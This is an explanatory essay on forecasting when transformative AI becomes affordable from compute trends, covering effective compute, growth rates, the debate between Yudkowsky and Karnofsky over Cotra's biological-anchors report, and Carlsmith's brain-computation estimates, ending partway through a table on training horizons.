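# Can We Forecast the Compute and Resources Needed for Transformative AI?

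## What does a forecast of the resources for transformative AI state?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether developers will build it. Some forecasts estimate the date from the resources required. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to build such a system, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and looks for the year in which they can afford enough. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

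### The target

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added a longer one. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance. It would also qualify if, at about the cost of employing people, it could do the jobs that accounted for most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016. The third case is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the short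 definition misunderstood it.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky's example is AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science dramatically.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. It matches people across most cognitive work, so it could stand in for almost any colleague in an office. The exact threshold varies between reports. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work. Superintelligence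 (ASI) is well beyond human ability in most domains. *From AGI to ASI* requires it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

These distinctions move dates by decades, so a date is nearly useless without a stated target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

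### Counting computation

Forecasters count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers with decimals, such as adding the price of milk to the price of bread. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, while a hundred thousand such chips running without pause would need just under four months. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

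Most of the forecasts concern training, the long process of trial and error that makes a neural network useful. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains it with the example of speech recognition. The training program feeds the model a recording, the model outputs a guess at the words, and the program adjusts the model towards the right answer, repeating this millions of times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance each time somebody dictates a message to a phone. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers decide how to do the main training run. Training, inference and experiments can all use the same chips. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that revisits Cotra's forecast, therefore treats the length of training runs as a separate input, since a company could use those chips for experiments or customers instead.

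A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers can extend the curve to predict the error of a model larger than any yet built, but that prediction doesn't tell them whether the model would cause change on the scale of an industrial revolution. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted improvement very well within a limited range, though they also note cases where simple versions broke down.

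Methods also improve, so the same performance can be reached with less computation. This is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of computation to train as the company's much older GPT-3, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. According to the essay, "algorithmic" may be a misnomer, because better training data probably accounts for much of the gain.

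Effective compute combines physical computation and improvements in methods into one quantity. It is the physical computation multiplied by the gain in the methods' efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10^26 physical FLOP counts as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2023 terms.

### The requirement and the supply

A resource forecast combines two quantities that are easy to confuse, the requirement and the supply. The requirement is the resources needed to build a given kind of AI with the knowledge available at a given date. The supply is the resources developers will have at that date. Estimating when that AI could be built means comparing the two, so even a precise forecast of the supply gives no date without an estimate of the requirement.

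Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report divides the problem into two questions. The first is how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and the second is how likely it is that somebody can afford that much in a particular year. Forecasters can approach the second by extrapolating trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The guide calls the first "significantly trickier". Genewein and colleagues likewise consider growth in computation fairly tractable to forecast, but find it hard to forecast how computation translates into capabilities.

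Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has the comparison in its barest form. Write A for the gain from algorithms, I for the money that goes into a training run, F for the FLOP that a dollar buys and T for the requirement. The model counts transformative AI as achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T.

Multiplying money by FLOP per dollar gives physical computation, which the gain from algorithms converts into effective computation. T must therefore be measured in effective FLOP for the same reference year, which is 2023 in this model.

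A forecast can count algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute required or as an increase in the effective compute available, but not as both. Suppose the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with 2023 methods, and methods then become a thousand times as efficient. A forecaster can lower the requirement to 10^27 FLOP or count each physical FLOP as a thousand, and either choice gives the same date. Doing both counts the progress twice and, if available compute grows 10x a year, makes the forecast date three years too early.

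A similar mistake is to compare different kinds of computation. If the requirement is for one training run, the supply has to be what a developer can put into one training run, which is far less than the world's whole stock of chips. If only a tenth of a company's capacity goes into the final run, a forecaster who counts all of it overstates the supply by a factor of ten.

Forecasts also use computation as a proxy for a wider set of resources. Developers need chips, electric power to run them, training data, money to pay for everything, and researchers who know what to try. Epoch AI's guide gives reasons for singling out computation. Many of the algorithms behind deep learning existed decades before they worked well, and they became competitive once researchers had more computation. Computation is also easy to measure, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units.

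As Karnofsky spells out, the choice assumes that transformative AI would probably follow if somebody could pay for the computation. It might not, because developers would also have to hire the researchers, run the experiments and, perhaps hardest, set up a way for a model to make an enormous number of attempts at a task such as scientific research. So, strictly, the comparison gives the year in which enough computation becomes affordable. Epoch AI says readers should not take its own model's output as its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

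### How fast the supply grows

Growth in effective compute has three components, and Genewein and colleagues put a round number on each. Better hardware has raised the computation that a dollar buys by about 1.5x a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5x a year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about 3x as efficient each year. The components compound, so the growth rates multiply:

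1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10x, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years of that would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Genewein and colleagues stress that each component of the 10x figure is uncertain (hardware perhaps least), that the uncertainties compound, and that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. They place 10x at the lower end of published estimates. The physical part, hardware and investment, is easy to check. Together they come to 3.75x a year, close to the roughly 4x a year at which the largest training runs have grown over the decade. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates somewhat faster growth, about 5x a year, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x.

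On a logarithmic scale the components add, with hardware contributing 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, investment 0.40 and algorithms 0.48. Algorithms account for nearly half of the growth, and researchers find their progress the hardest component to measure. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10x a year for it, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Investment cannot outgrow the economy forever, but if it stopped growing, hardware and algorithms together would still produce growth of 4.5x a year on these figures.

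### From a gap to a date

Suppose the supply today is S and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is S × g^t. Setting that equal to the requirement R and solving for t gives

years to crossing = log10(R / S) / log10(g).

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude that developers gain each year.

The supply and requirements in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. The supply is 10^27 effective FLOP for one training run, counted with today's methods. That scale is realistic, since the largest known run in Epoch AI's figures, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. One forecaster believes that transformative AI requires 10^30 FLOP, and another believes that it requires 10^37. At the price that Epoch AI's model assumes for 2023, about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the supply would cost $2.5 billion.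 The lower requirement would cost $2.5 trillion, and the higher one would cost $25 million trillion, far more than the world's total wealth.

| Growth in effective compute | Years until 10^30 | Years until 10^37 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 3.6x a year | 5.4 | 18 | 12.6 |
| 1.5x a year | 17 | 57 | 40 |

The top row uses the rounded DeepMind rate. The middle row uses 3.6x, the growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's forecast and to Tom Davidson's successor to it. By coincidence, 3.6x is also the post's more recent figure for physical computation alone, so the row also represents the case where algorithms stop improving. In the bottom row, only hardware improves.

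If compute grows 10x a year, each factor of ten in the estimated requirement adds one year to the forecast. Two estimates that differ by a factor of ten million are then only seven years apart, so forecasters with very different pictures of the technology can end up in the same decade. Each factor of ten adds 1.8 years if compute grows 3.6x a year and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5x, and at that slowest rate the same two estimates are about 40 years apart. A gap this wide is plausible. In the group of estimates to which Cotra gave most weight, the median requirement ran from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on a single assumption about how models learn.

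Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, change the whole wait in proportion. Lowering growth from 10x to 3.6x a year delays the near crossing by 2.4 years and the far one by eight. An accurate growth rate therefore matters more to someone who thinks the requirement is remote than to someone who thinks it is close.

The formula also assumes that growth stays constant. If growth slows, the forecast date can depend on the requirement much more than the top row suggests. If the supply grows by 10x a year for five years and then, once money and algorithmic ideas run out, by only 1.5x a year, it still reaches a requirement of 10^30 in year 3. But it reaches a requirement of 10^37 in about year 33 instead of year 10, so the gap between the two dates grows from seven years to about 30.

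## Can the requirement be known before the method is?

The formula for the crossing date assumes that the requirement R is known. But nobody has built transformative AI or finished a design for it, so forecasters have to estimate R without knowing what the system will consist of. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), argues that they can't do this and should stop trying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about advanced AI since his teens. He set out the argument as a mostly invented dialogue with earlier forecasters and a character named "OpenPhil", who stands for Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy. OpenPhil's answers are therefore Yudkowsky's guesses at his opponents' case. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, published a reply the same month.

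### Hardware, knowledge and an unknown function

On Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of AGI depends on the hardware available each year, on how much people know by then about cognition and algorithms, and on a function that gives the hardware required at each level of knowledge. Write S(t) for the hardware in year t, K(t) for the knowledge and R(K) for the function. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

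S(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Better methods count as a fall in R, so S measures only physical computation. Yudkowsky grants that forecasters can extrapolate S. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted the supercomputers of 2010 almost exactly. K is much harder to plot, because nobody has a better unit for it than something like the number of published papers. Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about R(K), and ignorance of any one of the three is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

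Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that says the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law were exactly true, and somebody estimated that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people alive have about 190. The ten-point gap would close in 15 years, and someone could then destroy the world. The trend and the arithmetic are both correct, but the forecast is worthless because the estimate of 200 has no basis. Yudkowsky thinks AGI forecasts likewise combine a well-measured trend in computing with a starting level that nobody has measured.

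He still predicts that AGI will come eventually. The available hardware grows, and the hardware required falls as people learn more, so at some point there should be enough. This isn't guaranteed, since either trend could level off first. He relies on the brain as proof that the problem has a solution, and on the progress researchers keep making towards it.

He also claims to know something about one end of R(K). He is confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another in the same time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't true in general. Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence,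 and he puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. Even if all of this is right, it concerns R at a level of knowledge far above ours and gives no figure for R in 2030.

With effective compute growing between 3.6x and 10x a year, an error of five orders of magnitude in R moves the date by five to nine years, which a forecaster could accept. But if Yudkowsky is right, the forecaster has no grounds for assuming the error is five orders of magnitude rather than 15.

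### The 20-watt argument

Cotra's report, like Moravec's earlier book, estimates the compute requirement partly from how much computation the human brain performs. Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that if forecasting from the brain's use of a resource were generally sound, it would work for energy as well as computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

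People reject comparing the brain's energy use with an AGI's because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons burn food to pump ions across membranes, while chips switch electric current through transistors. Hardly anyone knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own. Yudkowsky says this ignorance is the only reason comparing their computation looks any better. If we learned the details, he argues, we would see how different the two are and drop that comparison too.

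Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, adds the case of a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he assumes that a ship must be as large as the moon to do the same. The largest ship in 1858, the Great Eastern, is about 200 metres long. He takes the moon to be 350 kilometres across (the post deliberately allows an error of about a factor of ten), which is 1,750 times as long, or 10.8 doublings. Ships double in length about every 18 years, so this would take about 194 years. He therefore predicts spaceships in 2052, the median year in Cotra's report, because he is extrapolating the length of ships and doesn't know about rockets.

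In an answer that *Biological Anchors* quotes at length, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved as computation does. He would need a sensible measure of power that left out waste, with no better measure available. AI would have to improve systematically as that measure rose, show roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power, and be just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions and power doesn't.

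This is a good answer to the reductio, but it relies on different evidence. The ships in the Victorian example got longer for decades without getting any nearer to leaving the water, so length was a bad guide from the start. AI systems have improved as their computation grew, which is a reason to watch computation, but that evidence doesn't depend on any measurement of the brain. The 20-watt argument defeats the inference that a machine will have a brain's abilities just because it has a brain's worth of computation, but not a forecast that is based on how existing systems improve and uses the brain as a rough reference point.

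### Can wide intervals rescue the estimate?

Cotra estimated the requirement in several ways, put a wide distribution around each estimate and combined them. Yudkowsky replies that if the quantity is irrelevant, estimating it in several ways does not help. In the joke about IQ, an analyst could guess the IQ needed to destroy the world in three ways and the highest IQ alive in five, then combine the distributions. The result would look much more serious than "200 minus 190" but would be no more informative. He worries that the extra calculations make things worse, because readers give a report more authority when it is long and states its own uncertainty.

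An interval protects a forecaster against errors in measuring the right quantity. Suppose a forecaster uses a comparison with the brain to estimate the requirement at 10^33 FLOP, give or take five orders of magnitude. If the comparison is irrelevant, widening the margin to eight orders of magnitude makes the range more likely to include the true value, but there is still no reason to center it on 10^33 rather than 10^29 or 10^38. The median date that everyone quotes depends on that center.

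The character "OpenPhil" asks in return where a probability distribution should come from if not from calculations like these. Yudkowsky doesn't have much of an alternative. He accepts that anyone who makes plans is acting on some implicit distribution, and he admits that his own behaviour suggests a median well before 2050, though he refuses to name a year. He advises treating such probabilities as intuitions, expecting them to be poor, and not counting on more than about two years' warning. That is consistent, but it gives other people nothing to check, whereas a forecaster who publishes the calculation at least shows them which assumption to dispute.

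### Popper and MacIntyre on predicting discoveries

Philosophers made a more general version of the argument long before anybody forecast AI from computing trends. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gives it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. As Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, describes the book, Popper was attacking political theories that believe in inexorable and predictable laws of history. The core of the argument has three steps:

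1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

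Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, applies the point to inventions in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so has already invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

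Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects to step 2. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then by definition we have none of it now, but the definition can't show how much such knowledge there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but the class may still know every answer. The article expects surprising discoveries, and disputes only that logic guarantees them.

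Transformative AI may need an idea that nobody has had yet, or it may need only more computation, more data and many small improvements to existing ideas. This is a question of fact that Popper's argument doesn't settle. His conclusion is also about the course of history as a whole, and a forecaster who can't predict that may still predict the price of a chip.

MacIntyre's argument comes closer because it concerns a particular invention. It rules out estimating what an uninvented machine will require by adding up the requirements of its parts. But people can often describe an invention by what it does. Mises Wire, part of the objection's own literature, mentions that people early in the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set. And a Stone Age forecaster with no concept of a wheel could still have put an upper limit on the labor needed to move a load, because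 the least laborious method would never take more than the porters already in use.

### Better methods and different methods

Cotra did allow for progress in methods by assuming that the computation required for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this describes people getting steadily better at the same approach. He says that if AGI arrives around 2040, its makers will have taken an "algorithmically different approach" that uses computation in a way the 2020 model doesn't include.

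He tests the halving rate on the past. By his estimate, it implies that AI became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a team with only the ideas of 2006 should be able to match any deep learning result of 2021 by using 50 times the computation. He finds that absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to find ways of training networks with more than a few layers, and extra computation would mostly have been wasted.

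A comparison of chess programs by the researcher Paul Christiano, cited in *Biological Anchors*, shows how both sides could be right about the same history. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the actual winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware contributed far more than software. But if the target is the 2015 standard of play, software looks much more important, because the old programs barely improve with more computation and can't reach that standard at any realistic cost.

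Mark Xu, another commenter quoted there, suggests that this happens because each algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and beyond that range the returns fall steeply. New algorithms are somewhat more efficient within the old range, but they mainly extend it. If so, a halving rate measured on a task that older methods could already do is weak evidence about a task they could not do at all. For such a task, R stays out of reach until somebody finds the new method, then drops at once to the amount of computation that method needs.

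A change of this sort is a paradigm shift, meaning a change of method large enough that computation is used in a different way, not merely more efficiently. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such shifts from evolutions of the current paradigm, such as giving models much longer working memory or letting them go on learning after training. Many researchers are working on the evolutions, and we can at least list them. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising it. Genewein and colleagues judge that predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible". They also describe a fairly broad consensus that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI without additions, though they expect evolutions to supply at least some of these.

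Genewein and colleagues also point to evidence that most recent efficiency gains came from many incremental changes, and few from breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. This supports assuming a smooth rate of improvement, as Cotra does, for as long as the deep learning paradigm lasts. It is weak evidence about the next paradigm, because almost all of the gains were made within deep learning and the record has hardly any examples of a paradigm change.

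The researcher Carl Shulman offers a different defense of using computing trends. He argues that researchers tend to find new approaches once they have enough computation to try them. Because computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, he attributes most progress to hardware, including much of the progress in software. K(t) would then follow S(t) with a lag, and a forecaster who extrapolated hardware would be tracking both. Vanessa Kosoy asks in reply why one smooth relation between computation and performance should persist across very different algorithms, and nobody in the exchange fully answers her. If Shulman is right, the timing of paradigm shifts is less mysterious than Yudkowsky thinks, though the size of the drop in R remains unknown.

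### The estimate as an upper bound

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky has mistaken the purpose of Cotra's estimate. Cotra estimated the cost of one route to transformative AI, training a very large neural network with methods like those of 2020. She did not predict that developers would take this route. She argued that by the time they can afford it, someone may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. Its cost is therefore a soft upper bound on the requirement, meaning that this amount will probably be enough and less may suffice.

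The argument is easier to test in symbols. Let each method m have a cost c(m), which is infinite if the method doesn't work, and let M(K) be the set of methods open to people with knowledge K. The requirement is the cost of the cheapest one:

R(K) = the minimum of c(m) over all m in M(K).

Learning something new adds methods to the set and removes none, so R(K) never rises as K grows. If one method in the set works at a cost of U, then

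R(K) ≤ U,

and this stays true however much people learn afterwards, and whatever it is that they learn. That is how a forecaster can say something about the requirement without foreseeing the invention. Neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's touches it.

This is consistent with the history of AI. Deep learning uses vastly more computation than the chess programs of Moravec's day, but those programs could not do what deep learning does on any budget anyone had. R had been higher than people thought all along, and they raised their estimates as they found that the methods they had hoped would need little computation didn't work.

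Usually the forecaster isn't sure that the costed method works. Let W be the event that it works at a cost of U or less, and let p be the probability of W. Whenever W is true, R(K) ≤ U. R(K) may also be below U when W is false, because some other method may be cheap enough. So

P(R(K) ≤ U) ≥ p.

Suppose U is 10^33 FLOP and p is 0.7. Then the chance that 10^33 FLOP is enough is at least 70%. We can't tell from the inequality how far below 10^33 FLOP the true requirement lies, and it sets no limit on the requirement in the other 30% of cases.

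If p is at least one half, the chance that R is at or below U is also at least one half, so the median of R can't be above U. If p is 0.3, the inequality allows the median to be far above U. A soft upper bound on the median therefore requires a method that is more likely than not to work, or some other reason to expect an alternative that needs no more than U.

Estimating the compute for several methods helps only to the extent that the methods could fail independently. If two methods each have an independent 40% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. If either both work or both fail, the chance stays at 40%. Cotra's estimates share an assumption that local search (small repeated adjustments of the kind that trains neural networks) can find a transformative model if it has enough computation, so doubts about that assumption affect most of them at once.

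Choosing a method that uses an absurd amount of computation can also make p high, but the resulting bound is useful only if U is an amount that somebody might one day be able to use. In principle, a Go program could search every possible game, and developers with no idea how to build a mind could simulate evolution until something intelligent came out. *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's view that knowledge and computation trade off against each other in this way, and has the Victorian scientist reply that one can always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess.

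A sound bound on computation doesn't by itself bound the date. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, for instance by 2025, because developers might have enough computation but lack the training data, testing or regulatory approval. She expected it to understate the chance by a date as distant as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

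She then treated these considerations as roughly cancelling out and read her results as a central estimate. Cotra was open that this step was a judgement combining many different considerations, but Yudkowsky's criticism still applies here. The inequality in the formal argument supports only "probably no more than U", while a published median of 2052 means "around U".

### Does the costed method work?

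Yudkowsky briefly considers the idea of an upper bound and responds by denying W. The idea assumes that the architecture whose compute the forecaster has estimated can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he calls "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that the GPT design of the time, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Moravec's forecast is an example of the same problem. Moravec assumed that engineers with a computer as powerful as a brain would soon work out how to program it. They didn't, so his figure was not an upper bound.

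Karnofsky answers that he doesn't expect the exact GPT architecture to work either. He thinks something not too far from it would be a strong contender, given enough computation and decades to develop new techniques and training environments. He changes one word of his opponent's phrase to call the assumption tentative and probably true.

So the two men disagree about whether p is above one half. The route whose requirements have been estimated bounds the median only if it is. This is a question about neural networks, so experiments can provide evidence on it, but general arguments about the unpredictability of the future can't settle it.

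Karnofsky's "something not too far from GPT, plus decades of innovation" is more likely to work than any fixed design, but it's harder to estimate how much compute it would need. The more the eventual method differs from the one whose compute Cotra estimated, the less her U applies to it.

Another weakness in Yudkowsky's case is the tension between his claims that estimates from biology are irrelevant to timing and that Cotra's dates are predictably too late. His own character "OpenPhil" points this out and asks him to choose between two positions. If her route would work and people will find routes that need less compute, her estimate is too high but is still a good upper bound. If her route might not work, her estimate is not an upper bound, but then nobody can call it predictably too high.

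He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and restates his position. He says we can learn very little from the estimate itself about when AGI will arrive, but his own model of the world separately makes him think that its dates are too late. This fixes the logic, because his claim that the dates are too late no longer depends on the estimate he has dismissed. However, the claim now depends on a model that he doesn't publish.

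He offers one argument for it, but warns that he sees it as a way to help people make the same mistake with slightly better results. The argument places methods on a line according to how much compute they need. Blind evolution, which had to produce brains from nothing, needs the most compute, and the computation of a single brain needs the least. Methods move towards the single-brain end as researchers learn more. He thinks gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's networks, is already about ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary end, and he expects further moves in the same direction.

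That is R(K) falling as K grows, which the definition guarantees. It doesn't show that Cotra's estimate is too high, because an estimate can also be too low. "OpenPhil" points out that the next paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec imagined. *Biological Anchors* calls this a pretty strong response, since Moravec expected AI too soon and Yudkowsky is betting that Cotra expects it too late.

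Karnofsky also doubts that a new paradigm is as likely by 2040 as Yudkowsky assumes. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. He suggests that if paradigms changed more often before 2012, it was probably because the field was making less progress. This is plausible, but deep learning's dominance over one decade is weak evidence that it will dominate the next two.

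### Two cases outside AI

Engineers and physicists have often had to estimate what a new technology would need before anyone had built it. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that sustains an explosive chain reaction, was about 600 grams. The accepted figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. They had the right theory but lacked a measurement of how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, and the value they assumed was much too high. This made the radius of their sphere about four times too small, and because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their estimate of the mass was too low by nearly two orders of magnitude.

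Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on the German project, erred in the other direction. In August 1945, just after learning of Hiroshima while interned in England, he told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. His mistake was more in his reasoning than in his data. He had calculated how large a sphere must be to hold nearly all the neutrons through about eighty doublings, but a chain reaction can keep growing even if many escape. Little more than a week later, he had reworked the problem and lowered his estimate to tens of kilograms.

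These physicists were in a far better position than anyone who forecasts AI. They knew what the device was, they had equations for it, and critical mass is a property of matter that experiments can measure. Their estimates still ranged from under a kilogram to a ton. But the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls was right on the most important point, that a bomb would need kilograms rather than a shipload, and it helped to start the British project. With effective compute growing 10x a year, an error as large as the memorandum's in a requirement for AI would move the date by only two years. The case suggests that a badly wrong estimate can still be useful if the mechanism is right. Yudkowsky denies that this condition holds for AI.

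Industrial plants are a less dramatic comparison. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (RAND, 1981), Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers compared early cost estimates with final costs for the first plants to use new chemical and energy processes. The early estimates were usually too low. The errors were larger when more of the plant relied on technology not yet used commercially, and when the project was poorly defined at the time of the estimate.

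Yudkowsky stresses that people find more efficient methods, which pushes the requirement below the estimate, U. The pioneer plants show a pressure in the other direction, because the method behind the estimate tends to need more resources than its planners expect. For the inequality to hold, p has to be the probability that the method works with resources U, which is lower than the probability that it works at all. Ordinary overruns are small in orders of magnitude, though. At growth of 10x a year, a training run that needs twice the computation its planners expected is delayed by about four months. The more worrying parallel is with the plants Merrow, Phillips and Myers studied that fell short of their designed output after opening, since a training run could also stay on budget and produce a model that can't do the job.

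## How do comparisons with brains and evolution yield a figure?

A soft upper bound needs a number for U, the computation that the costed method would use. Cotra estimates U from known biological quantities, called anchors: the computation that a human brain performs, the information in the human genome, the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first ones evolved. Each anchor also requires at least one assumption about how machines compare with living things, and these assumptions can change her estimate by many orders of magnitude.

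### The brain's computation

A brain has no arithmetic unit, so nobody can look up its FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares four methods of estimating this number.

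Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of very roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Biologists can measure synapses and firing rates approximately, but the allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP is a judgement about how much of a cell's chemistry matters for thinking. If a computer had to model that chemistry closely, the total would be much higher.

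The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do fairly well, such as the retina, which Moravec used. The forecaster takes the computation the machine needs and scales it up to the size of the whole brain. This is weaker evidence because no program does exactly what the tissue does, and other parts of the brain may need more or less computation for their size.

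Carlsmith's limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's FLOP/s. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The communication method compares how fast information moves around a brain and around a computer, but it is too undeveloped to give a firm number.

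Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra uses 10^15 as her central value.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra gives most weight to the idea that a transformative model would be a neural network of roughly brain-like size. She estimates the computation needed to train it as

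training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, people read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K·P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, where K and α describe how that number grows with the model's size. H is the horizon length, the subjective time each data point takes up. Multiplying H by the number of data points gives the length of training in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

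Cotra sets F at 10^16, ten times her central value for the brain, because the designs of 2020 were probably cruder than the brain's. The factor of ten is a judgement, though she had some evidence that the designs were cruder. In Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, the technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Cotra derives P from F. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input. At human speed, the model would process perhaps 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about two and a half words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settles on about 30, so P is about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

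Her central value for α is 0.8, which she bases on theory and on experiments with language models. It means that a model ten times as large needs about six times as many data points. For K, she uses 1,700 in a worked example elsewhere in the report. With these values,

P^α = (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10^11

K·P^α ≈ 1,700 × 3.8 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points

F × K·P^α ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon length.

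The last term to estimate is H, the horizon length. Cotra thinks anything from one subjective second to several years is plausible, so she splits this range into short, medium and long horizons.

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Result with the values above | Cotra's published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
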